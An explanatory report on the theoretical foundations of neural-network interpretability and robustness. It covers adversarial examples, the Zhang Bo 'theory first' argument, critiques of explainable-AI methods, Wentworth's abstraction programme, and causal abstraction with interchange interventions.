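# Theoretical foundations of interpretability and robustness for controllable AI

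## The question and the terms it uses

Interpretability and robustness are two fields of research on neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image recognition and most other current artificial intelligence (AI). Interpretability researchers study what a trained network has learned and how it computes its outputs, in terms people can check. Robustness researchers study whether a network keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs or conditions change, including when someone changes them on purpose. Both fields have many working techniques but little settled theory, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. Some think nobody can make AI secure, trustworthy, controllable and scalable without a theory of both. Others would build and test methods now and develop the theory later, or think methods and theory have to develop together.

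The disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of what is inside a network. Much of it also arises because people use the words "theory", "first" and "controllable" to mean different things.

### What is inside a network

The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built in 1958, is about the simplest network there is. It takes some numbers $x_j$, multiplies each by a *weight* $w_j$, adds up the results, and compares the total with a threshold $b$:

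$$y = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sum_j w_j x_j > b, \qquad y = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

With two inputs, weights of 2 and −1 and a threshold of 1.5, the inputs (1, 0) give a total of 2 and an output of 1. The inputs (1, 1) give a total of 1 and an output of 0. A modern network stacks many layers of such units, usually with a smoother rule than the all-or-nothing threshold, and the largest networks have many billions of weights. A program sets these weights during training by comparing the network's outputs with the right answers on many examples and adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

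The weights normally stay fixed after training. The *activations* are the numbers that the units produce as the network processes an input, and they are different for every input. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular combination of many units' values rather than the value of one.

A feature need not match any idea a person has. Zhang, Zhu and Su (2020), in *Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence*, describe an image network called VGG-16 in which one late unit, number 147 in its layer, responds most strongly to a small patch of a bird's head. The network relies on that patch when it labels a picture "bird". Pictures of people, beer bottles and horses that adversaries had doctored to contain a similar patch set off the same unit, and the network labelled them "bird" as well.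 Anyone who had called unit 147 the bird detector would have been half right. (Terminology doesn't help here: Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, complain that researchers use even the word "feature" inconsistently.)

People call a trained network a black box, which is odd at first sight, because anyone who has the file can read every weight in it and record every activation. Barez and colleagues point out that in this respect an artificial network is far easier to study than a brain. What is missing is the meaning. A weight of 0.037 in the twelfth layer is perfectly visible, and no one can tell by looking at it what it is for. Developers specify how a network learns, not what it learns. The box is black in the way that a page in an undeciphered script is black: all the letters are there. The practical cost, as Xinhua's *Chinese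 university aims to bring trust, resilience to next-generation AI* (2019) put it, is that people cannot predict when a model will fail or how. (Companies also keep the weights of many commercial models to themselves. That is a more ordinary kind of secrecy, and publishing the weights would end it without making them any easier to understand.)

Two tools from interpretability research come up repeatedly in this report. The first, a *probe*, is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. To find out whether a language model represents grammatical tense, for example, a researcher runs a few thousand sentences of known tense through it, saves the activations of one layer, trains a classifier on most of them and tests it on the rest. If the classifier does well, tense can be decoded from the activations, but the model may not use that information. To show that it does, the researcher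 needs the second tool, an experiment that changes the activations along the direction the probe found and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Such experiments distinguish *mechanistic interpretability*, which explains behaviour by a network's internal parts and their causal roles, from the rest of the field.

A probe finds only what researchers chose to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a short list of active features, drawn from a much larger stock, from which the original activations can be rebuilt. Researchers don't choose the features in advance; they look afterwards at which inputs activate each one and try to name it. According to Barez and colleagues, sparse autoencoders have extracted millions of features from large models. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation, such as a feature's name, matches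 what the network actually computes, and a plausible explanation can still be unfaithful.

### Robustness, and the Alps that became a dog

Xinhua's article defines robustness as acceptably high performance "even in worst-case scenarios", whereas accuracy measures average performance. Image networks were already very accurate by 2015. Zhang and colleagues cite a Microsoft network that year that misclassified 3.57% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, compared with 5.1% for people.

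They also give an example from their own group's work. Inception v3, an image network from Google, correctly classified a photograph of the Alps with 94.39% confidence. The researchers then deliberately altered the photograph, so slightly that a person comparing the two versions would notice no difference, and Inception v3 classified it as a dog with 99.99% confidence.

An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong. The most troubling part of the dog example is that the model's confidence rose. Confidence is a number the network computes from its own activations, not a record of how often it has been right. An operator who sent only low-confidence cases to a human reviewer would not have sent this one.

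A single picture shows that good average performance doesn't protect against the worst case, though it can't show how common such failures are. How much an operator should worry depends on the *threat model*, a statement of what attackers can see and change and what resources they have. An attacker who can edit the image file can do much more than one who can only stand in front of the camera. Many disturbances involve no attacker, such as fog, a worn sensor, or a type of customer who was missing from the training data. The problem has not gone away since 2020. In *工程系统深度神经网络鲁棒性*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) review the robustness of deep networks in engineering systems such as factories, power grids and self-driving cars. They describe a "robustness gap" between how fragile the networks are and what the engineering demands, and count it among the key bottlenecks to adopting AI in these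 systems.

### Four things that go by the name of theory

Someone who asks for a theory of robustness may want any of four rather different things.

One is a definition. Write $f(x)$ for the label that a network gives to an input $x$. A common way to make "robust at $x$" precise is to require that

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon,$$

where $\|x' - x\|$ measures how far the altered input is from the original and $\epsilon$ is the largest change under consideration. This proves nothing about any network. It does settle what counts as a failure, and it forces some choices into the open. If distance means the total change in pixel values, then a photograph turned by a few degrees is a long way from the original, though a person would hardly care, and the definition is silent about it.

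A guarantee is a proof that if certain assumptions hold, a certain conclusion follows. Zhang and colleagues set out a well-known one for learning from examples, where training picks, from a large family of functions, the one with the smallest average error on the samples. They assume that the choice of family and of error measure does not depend on the data, that the number of samples grows without limit, and that the samples are complete and free of noise. Since deep networks can approximate any function, the trained network then converges to the true relation between inputs and outputs. Zhang and colleagues add that real data are always incomplete and noisy, so the theorem, though valid, does not apply to networks trained on real data, such as Inception v3. A *certificate* is a more modest guarantee about one particular network, a proof that its output cannot change in a stated way for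 any input in a stated set.

Other laws predict behaviour and come from measurement rather than proof. The best known in AI is the scaling law, which describes how a language model's average error falls as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Developers use it to forecast how much a larger model will improve before they pay for one. They can do this without knowing why the law holds, but without that explanation they can't be sure it will continue to hold. *Historic Breakthroughs and Great Challenges in Intelligent Computing Technology* (Li, 2025) discusses whether the scaling law has hit a ceiling.

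Finally, there are impossibility results. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a perceptron can solve only problems in which a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) separates the two classes. In the standard example, a perceptron should output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The inputs (0, 0) must give 0, so $b \ge 0$. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) must each give 1, so $w_1 > b$ and $w_2 > b$, and therefore $w_1 + w_2 > 2b \ge b$. But the inputs (1, 1) must give 0, which requires $w_1 + w_2 \le b$, so no choice of $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ works.

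This proof is sound, but an impossibility result applies only under its assumptions, and people tend to remember the conclusion without them. Zhang and colleagues call Minsky's criticism fatal at the time because it helped to put neural networks out of favour for more than ten years. Yet a network with one extra layer solves the problem easily. Researchers did not yet have an effective way to train such networks, and later work provided one.

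The four differ greatly in how much work they require. A usable definition may take an afternoon, while a guarantee that covers the model a company is actually running may never be found. So "theory must come first" can be a mild request or a nearly unlimited one, depending on which of the four is meant. The phrase also leaves open what theory must come before.

### Before what?

On the strictest reading, theory must come before methods. In *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence*, the English version of their paper, Zhang, Zhu and Su (2023) write that "it is necessary to establish a new explainable and robust AI theory" to develop safe, reliable and extensible AI. In the 2020 abstract, they had called for a new "theory and method" together. The change may be only editorial, but it makes a large difference to the meaning, because if theory must come first, every useful method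 found by trial and error counts against the claim.

A more moderate position is that theory must come before deployment, at least where failures are dangerous. Zhang Bo, the first author of both versions and a founder of the AI field in China, took this position in 2019, when he told Xinhua that AI for security-sensitive or safety-critical settings needs to be comprehensible and more robust. Under this view, researchers could still experiment freely in the laboratory, and companies could release low-risk products, such as an app for sorting holiday photographs, without waiting for theory. Trial and error in the lab is therefore no objection to it. A record of engineers safely running dangerous systems they didn't understand would count against it.

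Theory might instead have to come before anyone trains more capable systems. The closest practical example is the 2023 open letter that asked developers to pause work on models beyond GPT-4 for six months. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed it. Like a requirement for theory, the pause would have stopped developers from raising capability until something else caught up, though the letter didn't demand theory. Huang later said that one shouldn't blunt a spear for being too sharp but should build stronger shields, which is closer to advancing capability and safeguards together. A rule about deployment would still let a company run its own poorly understood model internally. Only a rule about training would prevent that, but it would be far more burdensome.

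### Security, trustworthiness, controllability, scalability

*Security* is a system's resistance to people who try to make it misbehave. *Trustworthiness* is the state of deserving reliance, based on evidence that others can examine. It differs from trust, which people often place in systems that don't deserve it. *Controllability* is the ability of operators to make a system behave as they want, and to correct or stop it. *Scalability* is the extent to which a system, method or guarantee still works on larger models and wider tasks with a practical amount of resources. A system can have one of these properties and lack another. For example, an operator may be able to switch off a chatbot within a second even though any stranger can trick it into misbehaving.

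An influential statement of the theory-first case is in Chinese, so some of the argument also depends on translation. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 list is *anquan, kexin, kekao, kekuozhan*, which their English abstract translates as "safe, trustworthy, reliable, and extensible".

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety, the prevention of accidents, and security, the prevention of deliberate abuse. The drafters of a Chinese national standard for generative AI used "security" in their own English title. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation of the standard by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, mostly uses "safety" because the text is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems. The ambiguity also has political consequences. Some Western observers see Chinese documents on *anquan* as evidence that China now shares their worries about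 catastrophic AI risk, but China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) advises caution about that inference.

*Kekong*, "controllable", does not appear in the 2020 list, though Logogram reports that Zhang has elsewhere named poor controllability as a defect of present-day AI, along with poor robustness and explainability. He also thinks controllability should have limits, since a machine needs some freedom and initiative to become intelligent. In policy texts, the word also appears in the phrase *zizhu kekong*, roughly "independent and controllable", which refers to technology that a country can make and maintain without foreign suppliers. A model could fully meet that standard even if its operators had no idea how to correct it. The word is also used in marketing, as in a promotional description in China Daily (2021) of a "Safe, Reliable, and Controllable" AI platform from RealAI,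 a Beijing company that builds on Zhang's ideas and has him as its chief scientist.

The Chinese term *kexin*, "trustworthy", tends to cover related concepts as well. The *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a Chinese industry document in CSET's English translation, ties the term to AI that is controllable, reliable, transparent and explainable together, so an advance in any one of these could be mistaken for an advance in trustworthiness.

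*Kekuozhan* can be translated as "extensible" or "scalable". Engineers can add new functions and domains to an extensible system, while a scalable system keeps working as it grows. Zhang and colleagues chose "extensible" in both English abstracts. A method could meet that description by carrying over from images to text, yet still require an impractical amount of computation on a very large model.

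## The argument that theory must come first

Zhang and colleagues spend most of their 2020 paper on the history of AI and on a proposal for its next stage. Their argument for theory comes in pieces, some distance apart. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. Deep networks can fail badly on slightly altered inputs even when their average accuracy is excellent.
2. To find the cause, one has to look in the theory of machine learning itself.
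3. Most defences are empirical, meaning that researchers kept whatever did well in tests, and attackers broke many of them within a short time.
4. Therefore AI that is safe, trustworthy, reliable and extensible requires a new theory, one that makes AI explainable and robust.

The photograph of the Alps supports step 1, which hardly anyone disputes. Step 2 rests on the convergence theorem from the previous section, whose assumptions real data never meet. Zhang and colleagues point out that the choice of network matters a great deal with such data. A network that is too simple can't follow the pattern in the data, while one that is too complex also fits the noise. Standard techniques reduce this overfitting but can't make up for poor data. Zhang and colleagues also blame the black-box nature of networks, which pick up fragments that recur in the training pictures, such as a patch of a bird's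 head, but rarely pick up meaningful parts, such as a leg or a tail.

This explains why nobody can promise that a network will behave well, but not quite why networks misbehave. A network outside the theorem's assumptions might still have turned out robust. A better version of step 2 would start from the fact that training aims for a low *average* error. Suppose training goes so well that the network mislabels only one in a million randomly drawn inputs. An attacker searches for those inputs instead of drawing at random, and the average error gives almost no information about how hard they are to find.

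Step 3 comes from people with experience of the contest. Ordinary noise filters work poorly against adversarial examples because the small disturbance they leave behind grows from layer to layer inside the network. Zhang's group therefore trained a filter to make the network's upper-layer activations on the cleaned picture match those on the original, regardless of the pixels. The filter won the defence track of an international competition in 2017, but it is also an empirical method in exactly the sense of step 3.

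Zhang and colleagues state their conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. Right after the passage on broken defences, they write only that understanding networks' inner workings and building a new theoretical framework will be an important route to robustness, which leaves room for other routes. In the abstract, they write that AI needs the new theory.

### Third-generation AI

Zhang and colleagues want a theory that would combine two older approaches to AI. The first generation, in their account, consists of programs that reason with symbols and rules, such as Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. People can follow these programs' reasoning, but experts have to supply most of the knowledge by hand. The second generation, deep learning, uses data instead of that knowledge, but people can no longer follow its reasoning. The third generation would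 use knowledge and data together, along with the algorithms and computing power that both earlier generations needed.

They offer two designs. The *dual-space* model is based on their view of how the brain is arranged. One part handles perception with vectors (lists of numbers), another handles reasoning with symbols, and knowledge guides the step from the first to the second. To recognise a dog, the machine would find legs, a head and a tail and put them together, so in principle a doctored patch of pixels shouldn't be enough to fool it. The early results were modest. A six-layer network from the group, trained to use few active units on pictures with simple backgrounds, developed output units that responded to the outlines of whole faces, cars, elephants and birds. The design also calls for separating wholes from parts and parts from smaller parts, which the network could not do.

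The *single-space* model keeps everything in vectors, because computers process them fast, and tries to repair deep learning from within. In one experiment the group added a second term to the quantity that training minimises. In simplified form:

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda\, L_I(\varphi(x), s)$$

The first term is the usual penalty for giving the right answer $y$ too low a probability. The second penalizes internal features $\varphi(x)$ that stray from $s$, a set of understandable topics that the researchers had extracted from text. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the second penalty counts. The network still learns from data, but human knowledge also guides which features it learns.

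Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that too little is known about the brain to be sure of the first design, and that nobody could tell how far better algorithms would take the second. They recommended pursuing both at once and added that every improvement to deep learning would move AI forward, so they probably did not want methods to wait for theory.

Their remedy has aged worse than their diagnosis. One of their examples was a system that had to read a passage on plate tectonics, look at a diagram and choose how many types of layer lie beneath the continental crust: one, two or three. On such multiple-choice questions, they reported, the state of the art was only slightly better than guessing. Commercial chatbots now answer questions like this routinely. The large language models behind them have no separate symbolic part, and developers improved them mainly with more data, more parameters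 and more computing power, the ingredients of the second generation. (One could reply that the text used for training *is* knowledge, and that turning it into vectors is what the single-space model proposes. That may save the label, but the systems still arrived before the theory.)

The success of language models counts most against the word "extensible", since one model now handles tasks that used to take dozens of separate programs. It counts much less against the rest of the argument. Step 1 was not about ability, and the robustness gap that Jin and colleagues describe in 2026 suggests that deep learning is still fragile, even though doubts about what it could do have faded. A reader can accept the diagnosis without accepting the dual-space model.

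### Zhang on control

People around Zhang were using the word "controllable", which is missing from the 2020 list. In *AI needs to be safe and controllable, experts say*, an article for China Daily, Cheng (2021) reported that Zhang wanted AI to be "safe, reliable and credible". The headline's "controllable" came from other sources, including Tian Tian, the chief executive of RealAI, who was talking about core technologies and economic development.

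By 2022 Zhang himself was speaking about control. Logogram reports that at a conference in Wuzhen that year, he said people had expected to lose control of robots only once robots came close to human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary." The formal list did not change, however, and the 2023 abstract of *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence* still doesn't mention control.

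His practical advice has not waited for theory. In the 2022 speech he recommended rigorous evaluations, supervision of AI through research, development and use, and remedies prepared in advance for accidents. For deliberate misuse he wanted legal constraints. In 2023 he called for thorough evaluations and predictions as part of the design of autonomous systems, which Logogram compares to what California and the European Union now ask of AI developers. He has also argued, at dates Logogram doesn't give, for restricting machines that surpass human intelligence. He seems to want theory for the long run and supervision in the meantime. (Logogram notes that his post at RealAI, which sells safeguards for AI systems, gives him some incentive to stress the dangers.)

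### A plan in two stages

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, turned the idea of putting theory first into a plan. Zhang here is Zhang Yuhuai, not Zhang Bo. The best-known contributors, Huang Tiejun (introduced in the previous section) and the computer scientist Gao Wen, are listed last. Liu and colleagues trace the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks, to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an uncontrollable autonomous consciousness.

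They divide the countermeasures between two stages. In the research stage, scientists should finish verifying the underlying theory, make models interpretable, strictly limit the AGI's basic values and standardise the technology. In the application stage, they should prevent security problems that people cause, select the AGI's motivations and give it human values.

This plan is theory-first in a fairly mild sense. It places interpretability in the stage before use, which fits the rule that theory must come before deployment. But values come up in both stages, and the first stage includes standardisation as well as theory, though standardisation is as much administrative as scientific. The plan also needs a test for when the first stage is over, which means deciding how well people must understand a model before anyone may use it. Without that test, the order is easy to endorse, and it is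 hard to say when someone has violated it.

Logogram is unimpressed by the plan's details. Liu and colleagues propose to base AGI on meta-learning (learning how to learn), which they expect to make models easier to interpret. Logogram replies that a single mechanism for learning everything could well be more abstract than many specialised ones, and so harder to interpret. The paper also suggests evolutionary algorithms as a feasible route to human values, but soon afterwards describes recreating those values that way as extremely difficult. The plan is better evidence of the order some leading Chinese scientists favoured than of how to carry it out.

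### Methods before definitions

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reach a similar conclusion about the order of research by a different argument. They write about explainable AI, by which they mean methods for explaining a model after training. They complain that the field "has largely inverted the natural research order" by inventing methods before settling what an explanation is for or how to tell a good one from a bad one.

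Zhang's group had run into the problem earlier. To find the parts of a network that mattered for one decision, they attached a gate to each channel in each layer and searched for the fewest open gates that left the network's output nearly unchanged. The parts they found corresponded well with the categories of the pictures. But they conceded that methods of this kind force an explanation onto a finished model, and that whether the explanation matches the network's real mechanism was still open to debate. A sparse set of gates that reproduces the output is one account of the decision, but nobody had specified what would make it the right one.

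To measure how common this is, Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. It found that 77% of the papers offered a new method as their main contribution. Only 11% claimed to formally define interpretability or explainability, 11% reported a study with human users, and 56% claimed to test faithfulness.

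The method is rough, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that it records what papers claim, not whether the claims are sound. They checked 25 of the model's answers by hand, about one per question, and agreed with 22 (88%). If the error rate on the question about definitions was also 12%, the true share of papers with a definition could be anywhere from almost none to 23%. Either would be a small minority, so the main finding holds. A worse problem is that the thesis concerns explanations made after training, but only about 25% of the papers claimed to be mainly about those. About 50% claimed to be about models built to be interpretable from the start, which Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves prefer where feasible. The question about definitions was also strict. A paper that precisely defined its own narrower goal, but not interpretability as a whole, could count as a "no".

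They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Eight either had not checked whether the explanations were faithful or had assumed they were because the results matched their expectations. Fifteen did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Just over half had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and ten because rigorous research backed it. Still, 26 said the methods had helped significantly or moderately.

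The survey covered only 34 people, 70.6% of whom worked in universities, so it provides little evidence about practice in companies. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who like explanation tools may also have been more willing to answer. They add that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. The 26 users' satisfaction may therefore mean either that the tools work without theoretical foundations or that, without those foundations, users can't tell whether the tools work.

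Moshkovitz and colleagues first want definitions, claims that an experiment could refute, and tests tied to a purpose, which is much less than a theory of deep learning. Their model case is the counterfactual explanation. If a bank's program rejects a loan application, the explanation is the smallest change to the application that would have led to approval. Anyone can check it by making the change and running the program again. By contrast, the user of a sparse autoencoder must choose how sparse the features should be, and no one has established what that choice means for the explanation.

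They explicitly reject a pause on new methods. They also exempt research on model internals that mainly aims at scientific understanding, which includes much of mechanistic interpretability. The order they propose is logical rather than chronological, so researchers may start from a practical need or a failed test and work back to the missing definition. "Foundations first" here means that conferences and reviewers should give more weight to definitions and evaluation, and less to one more ad-hoc method.

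### Wentworth and the wrong units

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), has a more ambitious theory in mind. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, he hopes to eventually look through an AI's internal concepts, find one that would make a good goal, and redirect the system towards it. He thinks today's tools can't support this because of a gap in theory.

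Wentworth's example is a technique for editing facts in a language model, in which researchers find a simple component of the weights that seems to correspond to a human concept and adjust it. The edits aren't reliable, because the components are *polysemantic*: each one is involved in several unrelated things. Wentworth concludes that researchers have picked the wrong unit, though many people conclude instead that networks are just messy. He thinks researchers treat single neurons, simple components of the weights, or directions in the activations as the network's natural parts because those are easy to measure. His slogan is "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology" (an ontology is a way of dividing something into parts). He means that the network and the environment it learned from determine the parts, and researchers have to discover them.

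So he wants a theory of abstraction that would predict which concepts very different learning systems share when they learn from the same world. The theory would also have to cover human concepts, since translating a network's concepts into English doesn't help if the reader takes the English to mean something else.

He doesn't demand perfect precision. Suppose a measurable goal $\hat u$ is never further than $\epsilon$ from the true goal $u$. If $\hat x$ is the best option by the measurable goal and $x^*$ is the best by the true one, then

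$$u(\hat x) \ \ge\ \hat u(\hat x) - \epsilon \ \ge\ \hat u(x^*) - \epsilon \ \ge\ u(x^*) - 2\epsilon,$$

so the chosen option falls short by at most $2\epsilon$. The trouble comes when the approximation is good in familiar cases and breaks down completely in others, because a strong optimiser, or an attacker, tends to end up in exactly those others.

Wentworth's favourite example of a good theory is information theory. Engineers who want to stop a device from leaking a secret by radio can't rely on the leaked signal having zero correlation with the secret. If the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the signal is its square, the correlation is zero, but an eavesdropper who receives a 0 knows the secret exactly. *Mutual information* measures everything one signal reveals about another. It is about 0.92 bits here, and if it were zero, no eavesdropper could learn anything about the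 secret from the signal. He would like a definition of "concept" that is as reliable as this measure.

The analogy clarifies what he is looking for, but it doesn't show that such a definition exists for concepts in networks. One of his reasons for hope is that, as he recalls, most people in the early days of deep learning assumed networks were inscrutable, until the researcher Chris Olah looked at what individual neurons did and found a lot of structure that people could understand. This example counts partly against his argument, because Olah had no theory of abstraction, though Olah may have had a hunch from biology, where evolved systems also turn out to be more orderly than they look.

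The theory has not arrived quickly either. In *The Plan − 2022 Update*, Wentworth recalled privately expecting his programme to take about eight years, three for the core concepts and five for moving from theory to practice. The two would be intermingled, with more of the theory towards the start. Most of the time in even this theory-first schedule was for practice. In *Natural Abstractions*, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner formally proved several of his theoretical results and then criticised the programme's progress, its relevance to alignment and its research methods.

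### The missing premise

The argument that theory must come first assumes that empirical work cannot close the gap alone, which the failures of empirical methods so far don't establish. Repeated failures of defences might only mean that their inventors tested them too gently. And Zhang's group based its filter on an observation about how disturbances grow inside a network, which is more than blind trial and error but much less than a theory.

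The premise is true for some claims. Inception v3 takes a picture as input in the form of 268,203 numbers. If an attacker can raise each number by one step, lower it by one step, or leave it unchanged, there are $3^{268203}$ versions of the picture, a number with about 128,000 digits. Nobody can test them all, so a claim about every version requires a proof. This is why those who propose "guaranteed safe" AI start from proofs.

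Many uses don't need a statement about every input, though. If a system's failure rate is $p$, the chance that it passes $n$ randomly chosen trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds roughly $3/n$. Three million trials without a failure are good evidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, and running them requires no understanding of the network. But the trials must resemble the conditions of use. Zhang made this point about self-driving cars in Cheng's article, saying that no developer can simulate every situation in training. An attacker makes this problem worse by choosing the situation. Testing alone can therefore give strong evidence of robustness to worn sensors and familiar weather, weaker evidence for new conditions, and little for an intelligent opponent.

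Wentworth defends the premise in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, arguing that brute-force iteration typically doesn't work well unless theory has already narrowed the search. This is a generalisation about research, so only the history of research can settle it. Language models are an obvious case against it, although Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had benchmarks to measure its progress and explanation research has none.

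That answer seems to me the best support for the premise, but it applies unevenly to the two fields. A broken defence is easy to see, as when a model labels a picture of the Alps a dog. Researchers can learn from such failures without much theory, as long as they have agreed on what counts as a failure. A wrong explanation may have no visible effect and may go on looking plausible for years. The eight people in the survey who never checked could hardly have noticed one. Interpretability therefore needs definitions early, so that researchers can recognise errors and learn from them. Robustness needs theory most when someone wants a guarantee that covers attacks nobody has tried yet.

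## Theories of what makes an explanation of a network true

Zhang's group had no definition of what would make its set of gates the right account of a network's decision. *Causal abstraction* is meant to provide one by defining when an algorithm that people can follow correctly describes a trained network. *Singular learning theory* instead concerns why training produces one internal structure rather than another. Barez and colleagues include both in the mathematical appendix to their survey, though they consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough for the failures that matter most to safety.

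### When an algorithm describes a network

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) want a short algorithm to replace the complete but unreadable description that a network's weights provide. But an algorithm can produce the same outputs as the network through different internal steps, just as two programs can sort a list correctly by different methods.

The theory therefore compares how the network and the algorithm respond to interference, as well as what they output. Geiger and colleagues treat each as a *causal model*, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. The network's variables are its activations, and the algorithm's are quantities such as "the sum of the first two numbers". An *intervention* replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value, and everything that depends on it changes accordingly.

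A map connects the two models by assigning a group of the network's units to each variable of the algorithm and translating the group's activations into a value of that variable. The map simplifies the network by ignoring some units, treating several units as one variable, and treating different activations as the same value. This last simplification is often what makes an explanation good. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. It is misleading to explain that the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too.

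Call the network $L$, the algorithm $H$ and the translation $\tau$. For an intervention $i$ on the network, let $\omega(i)$ be the matching intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

$$\tau(\text{result of } L \text{ under } i) = \text{result of } H \text{ under } \omega(i)$$

for every intervention that the map covers. An experimenter can change the network and translate the result, or translate the change and run the algorithm, and must get the same answer both ways.

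### Swapping activations between two runs

Overwriting some of a network's activations with arbitrary numbers may put that part of the network into a state that no input would produce. An *interchange intervention* (or activation patch) avoids this by copying the numbers from another run. The experimenter runs the network on a *source* input and saves the activations at one location. They then run it on a *base* input, overwrite the same location with the saved activations, and run the remaining layers.

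*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary network that adds three digits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The hypothesis is that the network first stores $S = a + b$ at some location and then adds $c$. The network outputs 6 for the base input (1, 2, 3) and 15 for the source input (4, 5, 6), where $S$ is 9. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the base run's $S$ with the source's should change the output to 9 + 3 = 12.

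If the network still outputs 6, the copied activations made no difference, so the network either doesn't use that location or has the same information elsewhere. An output of 15 suggests that the location carries the whole sum, including $c$. An output of 9 suggests that it carries only one of the digits. An output like 47, which fits none of these explanations, might mean that the location holds a fragment of something that later layers can't combine with the rest.

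Unfortunately, 12 does not settle the matter. Each digit of this source is exactly 3 more than the matching digit of the base, so swapping in *any* two digits gives 12. The source (2, 4, 7) is a better choice, because its digits exceed those of the base by 1, 2 and 4, and every combination gives a different total:

| What the location carries | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 4, 7) |
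|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| $a$ only | 9 | 7 |
| $b$ only | 9 | 8 |
| $c$ only | 9 | 10 |
| $a + b$ | 12 | 9 |
| $a + c$ | 12 | 11 |
| $b + c$ | 12 | 12 |
| $a + b + c$ | 15 | 13 |

Even a well-chosen pair tests only one case, but the definition requires a match for every pair. The 1,000 possible inputs form a million ordered pairs, which a computer can test quickly. The experimenter also has to run similar tests on the location that is supposed to carry $c$.

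A network could pass all of these tests while storing $a$ and $b$ separately at the location and adding them later, because the experimenter always copies both together. The tests establish that only the sum of $a$ and $b$ at that location affects the output, but not that the network has already added them there. To find that out, the experimenter would have to swap smaller parts of the location separately.

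### Finding the right parts

In the addition example, somebody has already guessed where to look. With a trained network, making that guess is often the hardest part, as Wentworth's complaint about wrong units suggests. Geiger and colleagues show the difficulty with a small puzzle in which a network sees two pairs of shapes and must output "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two answers. The researchers first set the weights by hand so that the network would follow this algorithm, then confirmed that it did by running every allowed swap, more than half a million in total.

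They then trained a network on the puzzle instead. Its weights did not show whether it used the algorithm, because no group of units corresponded to "the first pair matches". But a method called distributed alignment search found a rotation of the activations, in effect a new set of axes, on which the algorithm described the network. Each variable corresponded to directions that spanned many units.

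The theory therefore doesn't require researchers to decide in advance whether the natural parts of a network are units, directions or something else. Geiger and colleagues even allow non-linear re-descriptions of the activations, and treat each choice as a hypothesis to test by experiment. But if the search has enough freedom, several different explanations can pass the same test.

### Scoring a partial match

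Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. More precisely,

$$\text{IIA} = \Pr_{i \sim P}\big[\text{the outputs of } L \text{ under } i \text{ and } H \text{ under } \omega(i) \text{ agree}\big],$$

where $P$ is a probability distribution over swaps that the experimenter chooses.

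The score depends heavily on the choice of $P$. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the score is ordinary accuracy, which gives no information about the network's insides. Rare failures can also barely affect the average. Suppose the adding network departs from the algorithm only when the first two digits of the source are both 9. This happens for 10 of the 1,000 possible sources, so the score is 99% if all pairs are equally likely. As with average error, anyone who deliberately picks those sources sees a failure every time.

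Geiger and colleagues present the score as one of many measures of faithfulness. They note that other researchers have used the largest mismatch instead of the average, and that safety may require a perfectly faithful explanation on some kinds of input but not on others. The largest mismatch is closer to what a security engineer needs, but it is much harder to establish by sampling.

The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues gives an example of partial success. They trained BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". BERT judged 88% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 46% for an older type of network. They hypothesized that BERT compares matching phrases, such as the two subjects, and combines the results step by step, like the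 logical procedure that had generated the correct answers.

They took 1,000 examples that the network had judged correctly and performed the swaps on a million ordered pairs of them. For each step of the procedure, they looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap agreed with the algorithm. They found sets of a significant size in BERT for almost every step, and much smaller ones in the older network. Probes could decode the relation between the two object phrases from nearly every location tested, but the swaps showed that BERT used it at only a few.

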